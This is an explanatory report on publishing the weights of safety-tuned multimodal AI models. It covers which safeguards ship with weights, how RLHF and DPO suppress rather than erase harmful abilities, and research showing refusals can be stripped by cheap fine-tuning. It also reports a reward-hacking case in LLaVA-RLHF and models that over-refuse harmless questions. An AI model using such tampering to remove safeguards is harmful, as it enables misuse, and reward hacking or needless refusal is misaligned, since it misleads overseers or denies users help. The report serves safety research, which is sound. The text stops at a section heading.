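# Publishing the weights of safety-tuned multimodal AI models: research benefits, removable safeguards and how to weigh them

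## What does a lab hand over when it publishes model weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a model is open-weight if anyone may download them. With the weights and the model's code, a person can run the model on their own machines. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models this way, as have many smaller developers. Most of these models have been trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Some are also multimodal, meaning they take in or produce images or audio as well as text.

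Published weights let outsiders inspect a model's inner workings, retrain it for a language or trade that the developer ignored, and keep sensitive data on their own premises, none of which they can do through a chat window. The weights also let them remove the training that made the model refuse some requests. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how to weigh those benefits against this risk, and much of the disagreement depends on what the download includes and omits.

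### Weights, and how a picture gets in

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection strength is called a weight, or parameter, and developers usually give a model's size as its number of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so nobody writes them by hand.

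Text enters such a network in short pieces called tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the layers then work on those lists. Images and audio can also be converted into lists of numbers. One example is Inkling, a multimodal model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The model cuts an image into patches of 40 by 40 pixels, and a small network turns each patch into an embedding, according to the company's announcement, *Inkling* (2026). It cuts sound into slices of 100 milliseconds and converts the strength of each band of pitch into numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). An 800-by-800-pixel photograph therefore makes 400 patches, and a minute of speech makes 600 slices.

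From there on, the same layers process everything. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, those layers are 6,144 units wide, so a word, a corner of a photograph and a tenth of a second of speech each become a list of 6,144 numbers in one sequence. Other multimodal models first pass each kind of input through its own, larger encoder. Inkling answers only in text, but a harmful request can reach it as a picture or a recording.

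Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not consistently answer questions or refuse them. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour answers that those people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, is part of these later stages.

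Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling in roughly this order. It began the later stages with examples generated by other open-weight models, then used most of the computing power for reinforcement learning, with over 30 million trial runs. The announcement describes automated graders and training to an "internal spec of safe model behavior", but does not call any of this RLHF, so it is hard to tell how much the training relied on human ratings.

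### Safeguards that travel and safeguards that stay

Safety tuning changes the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so a developer cannot lock the model's refusals in a separate file before publishing the rest.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a hosted system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some protections are in the weights and others are in the surrounding system, and a download includes only those in the weights. The table sorts the common protections, following Bengio and colleagues and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

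| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a downloader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | The effect: the model never saw the material |
| Safety tuning | In the weights | The effect, until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | On the host's servers | Nothing, unless the downloader adds a filter |
| Account checks and monitoring for abuse | On the host's servers | Nothing |
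| Labels marking output as AI-made | Mostly on the host's servers | Nothing dependable, since a local user can leave them out |
| Fixes for flaws that come to light later | On the host's servers | A new version, for those who choose to install it |

When OpenAI (2025) published its text-only gpt-oss models, it warned that businesses might have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. It called the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems. In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling sometimes goes along with role-play and indirectly worded requests on harmful topics, and it urges anyone who deploys the model to add content filters, rate limits and monitoring.

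That advice works for a company building a customer-service assistant, because the company has its own reasons to keep users from misusing it. It doesn't stop a downloader who wants the harmful answer, because that person is both the user and the operator and can run the model without added safeguards, leaving only the protections in the weights themselves.

### From hosted access to a fully open release

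Publishing weights is one point on a range of access from closed to open. Bengio and colleagues place models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo, at the closed end. Models that people can use only through an app, such as the image generator Midjourney, come next, followed by models that programmers can call from their own software through an interface known as an API. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further). In all of these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls.

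In an open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the lab hands over the files containing the model's weights. A fully open release also includes the training data, training code and documentation. Even then, the developer may attach conditions. For example, the BigScience project published the data and code of its BLOOM model along with the weights, but restricted how people may use them.

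One model can be available in several of these ways. Anyone may download Inkling, but customers can also fine-tune it on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's paid training service, or call it on several other companies' servers. The weights are the same in each case, but these options differ in whether anyone other than the user can monitor use or refuse service.

News stories and developers often call all published models "open source", which is usually wrong. Source code lets a programmer rebuild a program and change it at will. Weights are closer to the finished product. Anyone who downloads them can run them, study them and train them further, but cannot repeat the original training without the data and the code. The term also implies a licence with very few conditions, and Meta's Llama licences have several. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as licences get, but its release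 does not include everything needed to repeat the training. Tse and colleagues note that both the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation now treat openness as a matter of degree, defined by which components a developer releases and under what terms.

The missing training data is a loss for research. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents eight terabytes of openly licensed text for training text-only models, says that public training data lets researchers study how a model learns over the course of training, test what it has memorised, and audit the data itself. The paper also suggests why companies don't disclose their own data. Much web text is under copyright, the possible damages run to billions of dollars, and many site owners have begun to block the programs that collect it.

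### No recall, no view, no control over copies

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can correct it overnight or switch it off. Doubleword, a company that served a compressed version of Inkling over the internet, stopped accepting requests for the model on 30 October 2026, according to its *Inkling-NVFP4* page. Its customers had to find an alternative, but the shutdown did not affect people who had downloaded the weights.

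Nobody can do the same to a published model everywhere at once. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers. But a takedown does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues write that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release.

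This gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait. OpenAI waited in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati was at OpenAI at the time and that Thinking Machines' later models may not be open. Thinking Machines Lab also held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing them.

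The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model. With no user accounts, it cannot spot a growing pattern of abuse, trace an incident to an account or cut anyone off. It can still track the number of downloads, but not what people do with the model afterward. Because it cannot observe good uses either, both the benefits and the harms of open weights are hard to measure.

People can repost published weights, with or without changes. A user called xlr8harder has reposted the Inkling weights on Hugging Face as an *Inkling* "Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror". The page includes the licence but explicitly does not make Thinking Machines Lab's separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) a condition of use. The user made the mirror with Hugging Face's own duplication function, so the site could delete both copies, which makes the mirror weaker evidence than it may seem that a release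 can't be recalled. It does show that republishing takes little effort, even for one of the largest models available. Modified copies can be shared in the same way, so once one person removes a safeguard, everyone who downloads the result can benefit from that work.

### What came with Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published all 975 billion weights of the finished model, in both the original format and a compressed version. It also published the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Free software packages could run the model from the first day. Raschka used the configuration files and public code to find design details that the announcement had left out.

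The company kept the recipe. The release includes neither the training data nor the code that carried out the training, and the specification of safe behaviour is, as its name says, internal. What the public got about the data is a five-page form, Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). It gives the amounts in broad bands:

- more than 10 trillion tokens of text
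- more than a billion images
- more than a million hours each of audio and video

The form names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Under the heading for the most relevant websites, the company listed kinds of content, such as "academic" and "code-related", instead of sites. The form also mentions specialty datasets for safety, made with vendors and experts, but doesn't describe them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* covers the company's general practices rather than any particular model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest in it" and thought the model card was much shorter than those American labs usually provide.

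An outside researcher can measure how Inkling responds to a harmful request in a photograph and inspect the network's internal computations as it responds, but cannot check which training examples led to that behavior.

### Who can run it

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and its original format uses two bytes for each, which comes to 1,950 gigabytes. The compressed format uses about half a byte per parameter. The model activates only 41 billion parameters for each token, because it sends the token to a few of its 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts. This saves computation but not much memory, since the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be available.

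The table shows these calculations alongside the requirements Hugging Face lists, which include room for working memory. The B300 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre chips.

| Model | Weights alone | Memory required | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, original | 1,950 GB | 2,000 GB | 8 B300 or 16 H200 |
| Inkling, compressed | about 490 GB | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
| Inkling-Small, original | 552 GB | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
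| Inkling-Small, compressed | about 140 GB | 180 GB | 1 B300 or 2 H200 |

The published weights are too large for a home computer. Volunteers and small firms compress published models further, but a version of Inkling that is 86% smaller than the original still takes up about 270 gigabytes. This compression also reduces accuracy, with about 74% retained on the measure that Hugging Face quotes.

Small models can fit in a laptop's memory. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, which leaves room to spare on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which is text-only, has about 20 billion parameters and so takes up around 10 gigabytes. OpenAI's help page lists common free programs that run the gpt-oss models on a user's own hardware.

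Tse and colleagues conclude that because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, the danger of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This seems right about owning the hardware, but less so about access to it. Hugging Face rents out a ready-made setup for the compressed Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, or $880 for a 40-hour week, although it can cut off a customer. The requirements are also falling. Inkling-Small has little more than a quarter of Inkling's parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab reports that it matches or beats the larger model on many benchmarks.

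## What does RLHF change in a multimodal model, and what does it leave?

Many of the protections in a model's weights come from RLHF, which changes how likely the model is to give each answer it could already give. It has no step that deletes what the model learned in pretraining. RLHF also trains the model only on what developers ask raters to judge. For early multimodal models, developers usually asked whether answers were accurate about the picture and asked little or nothing about harm.

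### From people's choices to a reward

The developer gives an instruction-tuned model an image and a question, has it write two answers, and asks a person which is better. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model is often a copy of the first model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for an answer instead of text.

Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question, $y_w$ for the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained their reward model $r$ to make this loss as small as possible:

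$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all rated pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. For a text-only model the formula is the same without $I$. The formula assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the pair's loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 4, the predicted chance of that preference is 98.2% and the loss is 0.018.

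### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

In the next stage the model, written $\pi$, answers fresh questions, and training adjusts its weights to earn higher rewards. With no other limit, it would drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(I,x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

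The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for text-only models. The algebra does not change if the input includes an image:

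$$\pi^*(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\; \exp\left(\frac{r(I,x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. $\pi^*$ is optimal because, for a given image and question, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

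Suppose a starting model complies with some harmful request with probability 0.30 and refuses with probability 0.70. Let the reward for complying be 4 lower than for refusing, with $\beta = 1$. The odds of complying start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The new weighting divides them by $e^4$, about 55, which gives odds of 0.0078 and a probability of about 0.008. Out of 1,000 such requests, the model used to comply with 300 and now complies with about 8. Doubling $\beta$ strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which would then comply with about 55 of the 1,000.

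Compliance becomes rare but doesn't reach zero, because cutting it from 0.8% to nothing would add more to the penalty than to the reward. If each attempt is independent, a person who asks 100 times has a 54% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the reward model gives every complying answer the same low score, their probabilities all shrink by the same factor, so detailed, accurate answers make up the same share of the harmful ones as before. RLHF has changed how often the model gives these answers, but the knowledge behind them can remain.

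### DPO, the shortcut

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The term with $Z$ is the same for any two answers to the same question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives:

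$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

A developer can compute all of this from the probabilities the two models assign to answers people have already compared. In the example, the probability of refusing rises from 0.70 to 0.992, which contributes 0.35 to the bracket, and the fall in the probability of complying contributes 3.65. The total is 4, the reward difference the example started with.

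Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as standard RLHF. DPO has since spread to multimodal models. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, report that Alibaba used it to tune Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images. They consider DPO more stable than reinforcement learning and think it takes less computation, but they consider it less flexible because it learns only from pairs of answers and cannot easily combine several goals.

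The formulas describe an ideal end point. Real training approximates it by changing billions of weights and could damage some knowledge along the way, so whether the knowledge survives has to be tested. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how GPT-2 medium, a small text-only model, produces toxic language, and then used DPO to reduce it. They found that the capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and could restore the toxic behaviour.

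Their explanation attributes much of the change to weaker signals from a few "toxic" neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests that explanation on four text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and calls it incomplete. The two studies disagree about where in the network the change happens. Both fit the idea that tuning can suppress an ability without erasing it, but they concern rude language, which is very different from, for example, technical knowledge of weapons.

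### The first multimodal RLHF model was trained against invented details

In 2023, Sun and colleagues published the model, code and data for LLaVA-RLHF, which they described as the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. It combined Vicuna, an open-weight language model, with an existing image encoder. They wanted to stop the model from hallucinating, or describing things that are not in the picture. When shown a parked motorcycle and asked the gender of its rider, the original LLaVA model said the rider was a woman, while LLaVA-RLHF said the image did not give enough information to tell.

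Crowdworkers made 10,000 comparisons for $3,000, or 30 cents each. Their instructions were to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and, if neither had any, the more helpful one. The instructions mentioned harm only in a short proviso about helpfulness.

In early trials, the reward model often missed invented details because it had started from the same imperfect model it was meant to judge. This allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. LLaVA-RLHF did this by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model facts to check answers against, such as five human-written captions of the picture. They also reduced the reward for long answers, and for wrong answers where the right one was known.

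On a general conversation test judged by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF scored 94.1% of what text-only GPT-4 scored, compared with 86.3% for its starting model and 81.0% for the original LLaVA. On a new set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, its score rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Ordinary RLHF, without the extra facts, still raised the conversation score to 93.4%, but it didn't make the answers more accurate, since the hallucination score stayed at 1.8.

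None of these tests contains harmful requests. Later projects mostly shared the aim of reducing hallucinations, which appears repeatedly in the tables of studies that Nguyen and colleagues compiled. A model can therefore be "RLHF-tuned" without being safety-tuned, and researchers have since measured the difference.

In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) further trained one copy of the multimodal model Qwen2-VL-7B, which had already been trained on safe answers, on several published sets of human or AI preferences. Training on RLHF-V, a collection of about 5,700 human corrections of hallucinations, moved the average score on eight safety benchmarks from 87.1 to 87.2. Two sets of preferences about safety raised it to about 94.

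Training a model to hallucinate less can even make it more likely to give harmful answers. In *AM3Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two other multimodal models on RLHF-V and tested each on four safety benchmarks. Harmful answers became more common in five of the eight comparisons, and on one benchmark they rose from 44% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They fell most on a benchmark where the judge, GPT-4o, nearly always rated the new answers less helpful than the old ones, so some of the apparent gain in safety may reflect worse answers in general.

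### Adding vision to a model that already refuses

Many multimodal models began as text-only models that their developers safety-tuned before training them to handle images, so one could reasonably expect the underlying language model to supply the missing refusals. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the refusals survive the image training.

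They started with Llama 2 Chat 7B, a text-only model that Meta had tuned with RLHF, and trained it on the image-and-text data used for LLaVA. To rule out bad data as the cause, they first removed every example that automatic text or image filters flagged. They then used an AI classifier to measure how often each version gave harmful answers. They also measured how often each version refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

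The researchers repeated the vision training on Tulu 2, a text-only model of the same design that had not been through RLHF, so they could add preference training themselves.

| Model | Harmful answers to text | Harmful answers with images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, text-only | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| with vision | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| with vision and safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
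| with vision, then safety examples | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu 2 with vision | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| then DPO on text-only safety preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| then DPO on image-and-text safety preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Adding vision to Llama 2 Chat made harmful answers to text-only prompts five times as common, even though the training data was clean and the model's other language abilities barely changed. This may be partly because the model became more likely to answer questions in general. Llama 2 Chat was extremely cautious, and the version with vision also stopped refusing many harmless questions.

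One cause of the loss of safety seems to be that image training changes the weights that produce refusals. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the network's internal signals before and after this training and found large changes in a band of layers that earlier research had linked to refusals. When they held those layers fixed during training, the model lost less of its safety. Fixing other layers helped less, which makes it less likely that the link is a coincidence.

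That protection worked mainly for text, which suggests that a second cause was the lack of images in the original safety tuning. No reward model had scored answers to images, so the tuning had not made harmful ones less likely. The Tulu rows support this. Training on preferences about text alone cut harmful answers to text by more than a third but hardly affected harmful answers to images, while training on preferences that included images reduced both.

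The remedies also had drawbacks. Training on safety examples after vision training brought harmful answers below 1%, but the model then refused most of the harmless questions, and its average score on three tests of image understanding fell from about 64% to 42%. Nearly all of that drop came from one of the three tests. Averaging the weights of two models worked better. The researchers combined 40% from the very safe model with 60% from one trained for conversation about images. The combined model was about as safe as the first and kept most of the second's ability.

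These models have 7 billion parameters and were built with a 2023 recipe, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism is more general, and anyone else who trains a published model further can weaken its refusals in a similar way.

### Training on pictures and harm together

By 2025 researchers were collecting human preference data that covered both images and harm. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators spend two months scoring and ranking answers to about 30,000 prompts, which produced over 120,000 comparisons. The annotators judged helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, but only about 2,000 of the prompts were about safety.

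Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that writes a short critique of an answer before scoring it, which it learned to do from annotators' explanations. They then used a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. On their own set of safety tests, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. For two models of around a billion parameters or fewer, it fell from 65.4% to 47.1% and from 46.6% to 38.9%. Only the largest model's rate fell by half or more, although Zhang and colleagues write that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half. That model also became slightly worse at resisting one kind of manipulated image and at identifying risks.

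In MM-RLHF, one overall ranking has to express both helpfulness and safety. A refusal might win for being safe or lose for being useless, and the model sees only the result. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, separated the two. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has one preference label for helpfulness and another for safety on each pair, and grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. From these labels they trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, and set the problem up as a constraint:

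$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

Here $x$ includes the image. A constraint of this kind is hard to train on directly, so they turned it into a contest between two quantities:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right]$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the model's overall reward and cost, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. While the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for harmful answers grows. Once the model keeps within the limit, $\lambda$ falls back, and training can concentrate on helpfulness. In their training run, $\lambda$ quickly climbed to its maximum, stayed there for a while and eventually dropped to zero. When they fixed $\lambda$ in advance instead, the outcome depended heavily on the value, and some values produced gibberish.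 The original constraint applies to every answer, but the version used in training applies to the overall cost, so a model can satisfy it and still give some harmful answers.

According to its published summary, Safe RLHF-V improves safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. These percentages are based on how often GPT-4o judged a tuned model's answers better than those of its starting model, not on a reduction in the number of harmful answers. A win rate of 0.5 would mean no difference. Across three multimodal models and three test sets, the safety win rates average 0.671, which is 34.2% above 0.5.

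Safe RLHF-V's main strength is that it balances safety and helpfulness. When Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety alone, it won 96% of the safety comparisons on their own test set but only 25% of the helpfulness comparisons. With DPO on helpfulness alone, it won 24% on safety and 85% on helpfulness. With Safe RLHF-V, it won 58% on safety and 77% on helpfulness.

Zhu and colleagues' retest, which counted harmful answers directly, gave less favorable results. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Safe RLHF-V cut the share of harmful answers from 49% to 31% on one benchmark and changed it little on two others. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the share changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any benchmark. The MM-RLHF method was also less effective than in its own paper. Its best result was a drop from 44% to 34% on the Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but four of them had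 also worked on Safe RLHF-V, so they seem unlikely to have wanted it to look bad.

Their own approach targets long conversations, in which a user can spread a harmful purpose over several innocent-looking turns. It first trains the model on about 500 examples to refuse, then applies reinforcement learning to whole dialogues, with a larger AI model scoring every turn in place of human raters. For the Qwen model, the share of harmful answers in eight-turn conversations fell from 48.9% to 28.1%.

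### When only the combination is harmful

Some failures involve a picture and a sentence that are obviously harmful only in combination. For example, a harmless request to help plan an event becomes harmful when it comes with a photograph of a riot. A model might miss the danger because it misreads the image, in which case better vision would solve the problem.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found that failure to recognize a hazardous detail explains only a minority of cases in which a model judges an unsafe picture to be safe. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differ in one small detail, such as a laundry detergent pod on a child's saucer, and asked three multimodal models whether a given request was safe. In 78 cases a model judged an unsafe picture to be safe, but in 61 of those it answered correctly when asked directly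 about the detail.

The researchers copied internal signals between the safe and unsafe versions and traced many of the failures to the point where information about the picture should reach the processing of the words that follow. Strengthening that link let the model catch 32 of the 59 hazards it had missed. The test concerns everyday accidents and yes-or-no judgements, so the finding may not apply when people are trying to get dangerous help. But it suggests that safety training has to teach a model what to do with a detail it has already recognised.

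Wu and colleagues' dataset tries to teach this directly. It has about 53,000 examples, which include 10,115 pairs with the same question and two different pictures, one making the request safe and the other making it unsafe. Alongside ordinary DPO, training compares the two pictures while holding the question and answer fixed. For an answer $y$ to question $q$ that suits picture $m$ but not picture $m'$, the extra loss is:

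$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[r(y;m,q) - r(y;m',q)\right]\right)$$

Here $r$ is the implicit reward from DPO. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to give an answer with the picture it suits, so a refusal that is right for one picture becomes less likely for the other. With this method, Qwen2-VL-7B's average safety score reached 96.9, compared with 71.5 for the version Alibaba published.

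Newer models have less room to improve. The published Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 92.0 in the same tests. Training it on Wu and colleagues' safe answers lowered the score to 90.5, and the preference stage then raised it to 96.4. But the 92.0 is an average, and the published model scored only 60 on the benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

### Refusing in one mode and complying in the other

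Several recent open-weight models let the user choose between a quick answer and one that reasons in writing first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, gave identical harmful inputs to both modes of Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, all multimodal. On a difficult benchmark, the rate of harmful answers was 14 to 22 percentage points higher with reasoning on. Between 25% and 31% of the inputs got a safe answer in one mode and an unsafe one in the other. In some cases, a model's reasoning led it to comply with a request that it refused when answering directly.

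The researchers' remedy, DuoAlign, trains both modes together with reinforcement learning, using another AI model as the judge. A safe answer gets a score of 0.6 and an unsafe one gets −1. If the final answer is safe but the reasoning contains harmful material, the reasoning gets −0.4 and the answer keeps its 0.6, so that the model does not learn to avoid the safe answer. When the quick mode does better on a given input, its average score also serves as a baseline for the reasoning mode to beat.

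A safety score can be misleading on its own. Training Qwen3.5-4B on a standard set of safety examples, a simpler approach than DuoAlign, raised the share of difficult inputs on which it was safe in both modes from 41% to 92%. But the share of harmless requests that looked suspicious and that it answered in both modes fell from 87% to 4%. DuoAlign raised the safe share to 68% and kept the answered share at 82%. It also narrowed the gap between the modes to 3–4 points across the three models.

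With DuoAlign, 27% to 32% of the difficult inputs still produced an unsafe answer in at least one mode. Wang and colleagues count an unsafe answer in either mode as a failure because the user picks the mode, and a person running downloaded weights can try both.

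## How easily can others remove or weaken the safety tuning?

Anyone with a model's weights can change the model itself, so they don't have to search for a mode or wording that gets past its refusals. Researchers call this tampering, which includes further training and direct edits to the weights. There is clear evidence that tampering with text-only models is cheap and can leave most of their other abilities intact. Researchers have tested multimodal models much less, and some techniques that work on text-only models fail on them.

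### From twenty cents to five hundred dollars

In an early demonstration in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of two text-only models, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten training examples. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20. The same year, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat for under $200 of computing, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The model's refusal rate fell to roughly 1%, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

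Such small sums are enough because RLHF can leave a model's knowledge in place. In the earlier worked example, RLHF divided the model's odds of complying by about 55. Someone tampering with the model only has to multiply those odds by the same factor and doesn't have to teach it any chemistry.

Removing safety tuning has stayed cheap as models have grown. In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a multimodal model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert could cut the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* The expert's time probably costs more than the computing.

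Safety tuning seems harder to remove from larger models. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that the difficulty rises with the number of parameters and that, in the largest models, removal has uncertain results and often reduces performance somewhat. It also reports a successful removal from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI published the weights of the larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. The Center wrote at the time that nobody outside the company could say how that model would behave after tampering.

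### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Until recently these results were hard to compare, because each team used its own models, tests and definition of success. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight text models through the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model, they searched for the most damaging version of each kind.

They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They excluded any altered model that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model can still be rated as harmful. When they dropped this rule, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful was one that had fallen from 59% to 18% on the general test, so its answers to harmful requests would probably have been of little use.

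Each of the 21 models had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74 for harmfulness while keeping its general ability. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Some models started with higher scores than others, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before any alteration.

Safety tuning did not consistently make models harder to tamper with. After tampering, the finished Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than the corresponding base models, but the finished Llama 3 models were more harmful than theirs. The reason seems to be answer quality. Both kinds of Llama refused about equally often after tampering, but the finished models wrote better answers, so training that makes a model a better assistant can also make it more useful to someone who has removed its refusals.

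The University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls the 21 models "leading" and among the most popular. That description is generous, because none has more than 8 billion parameters, several are base models, and five are versions of a single Llama model with experimental defences added. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller trial on two bigger text models, using one kind of tampering. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. These results show no sign that larger models are safer, up to 70 billion parameters, but the study provides no evidence about models ten or more times larger.

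### Ten minutes, and thousands of copies

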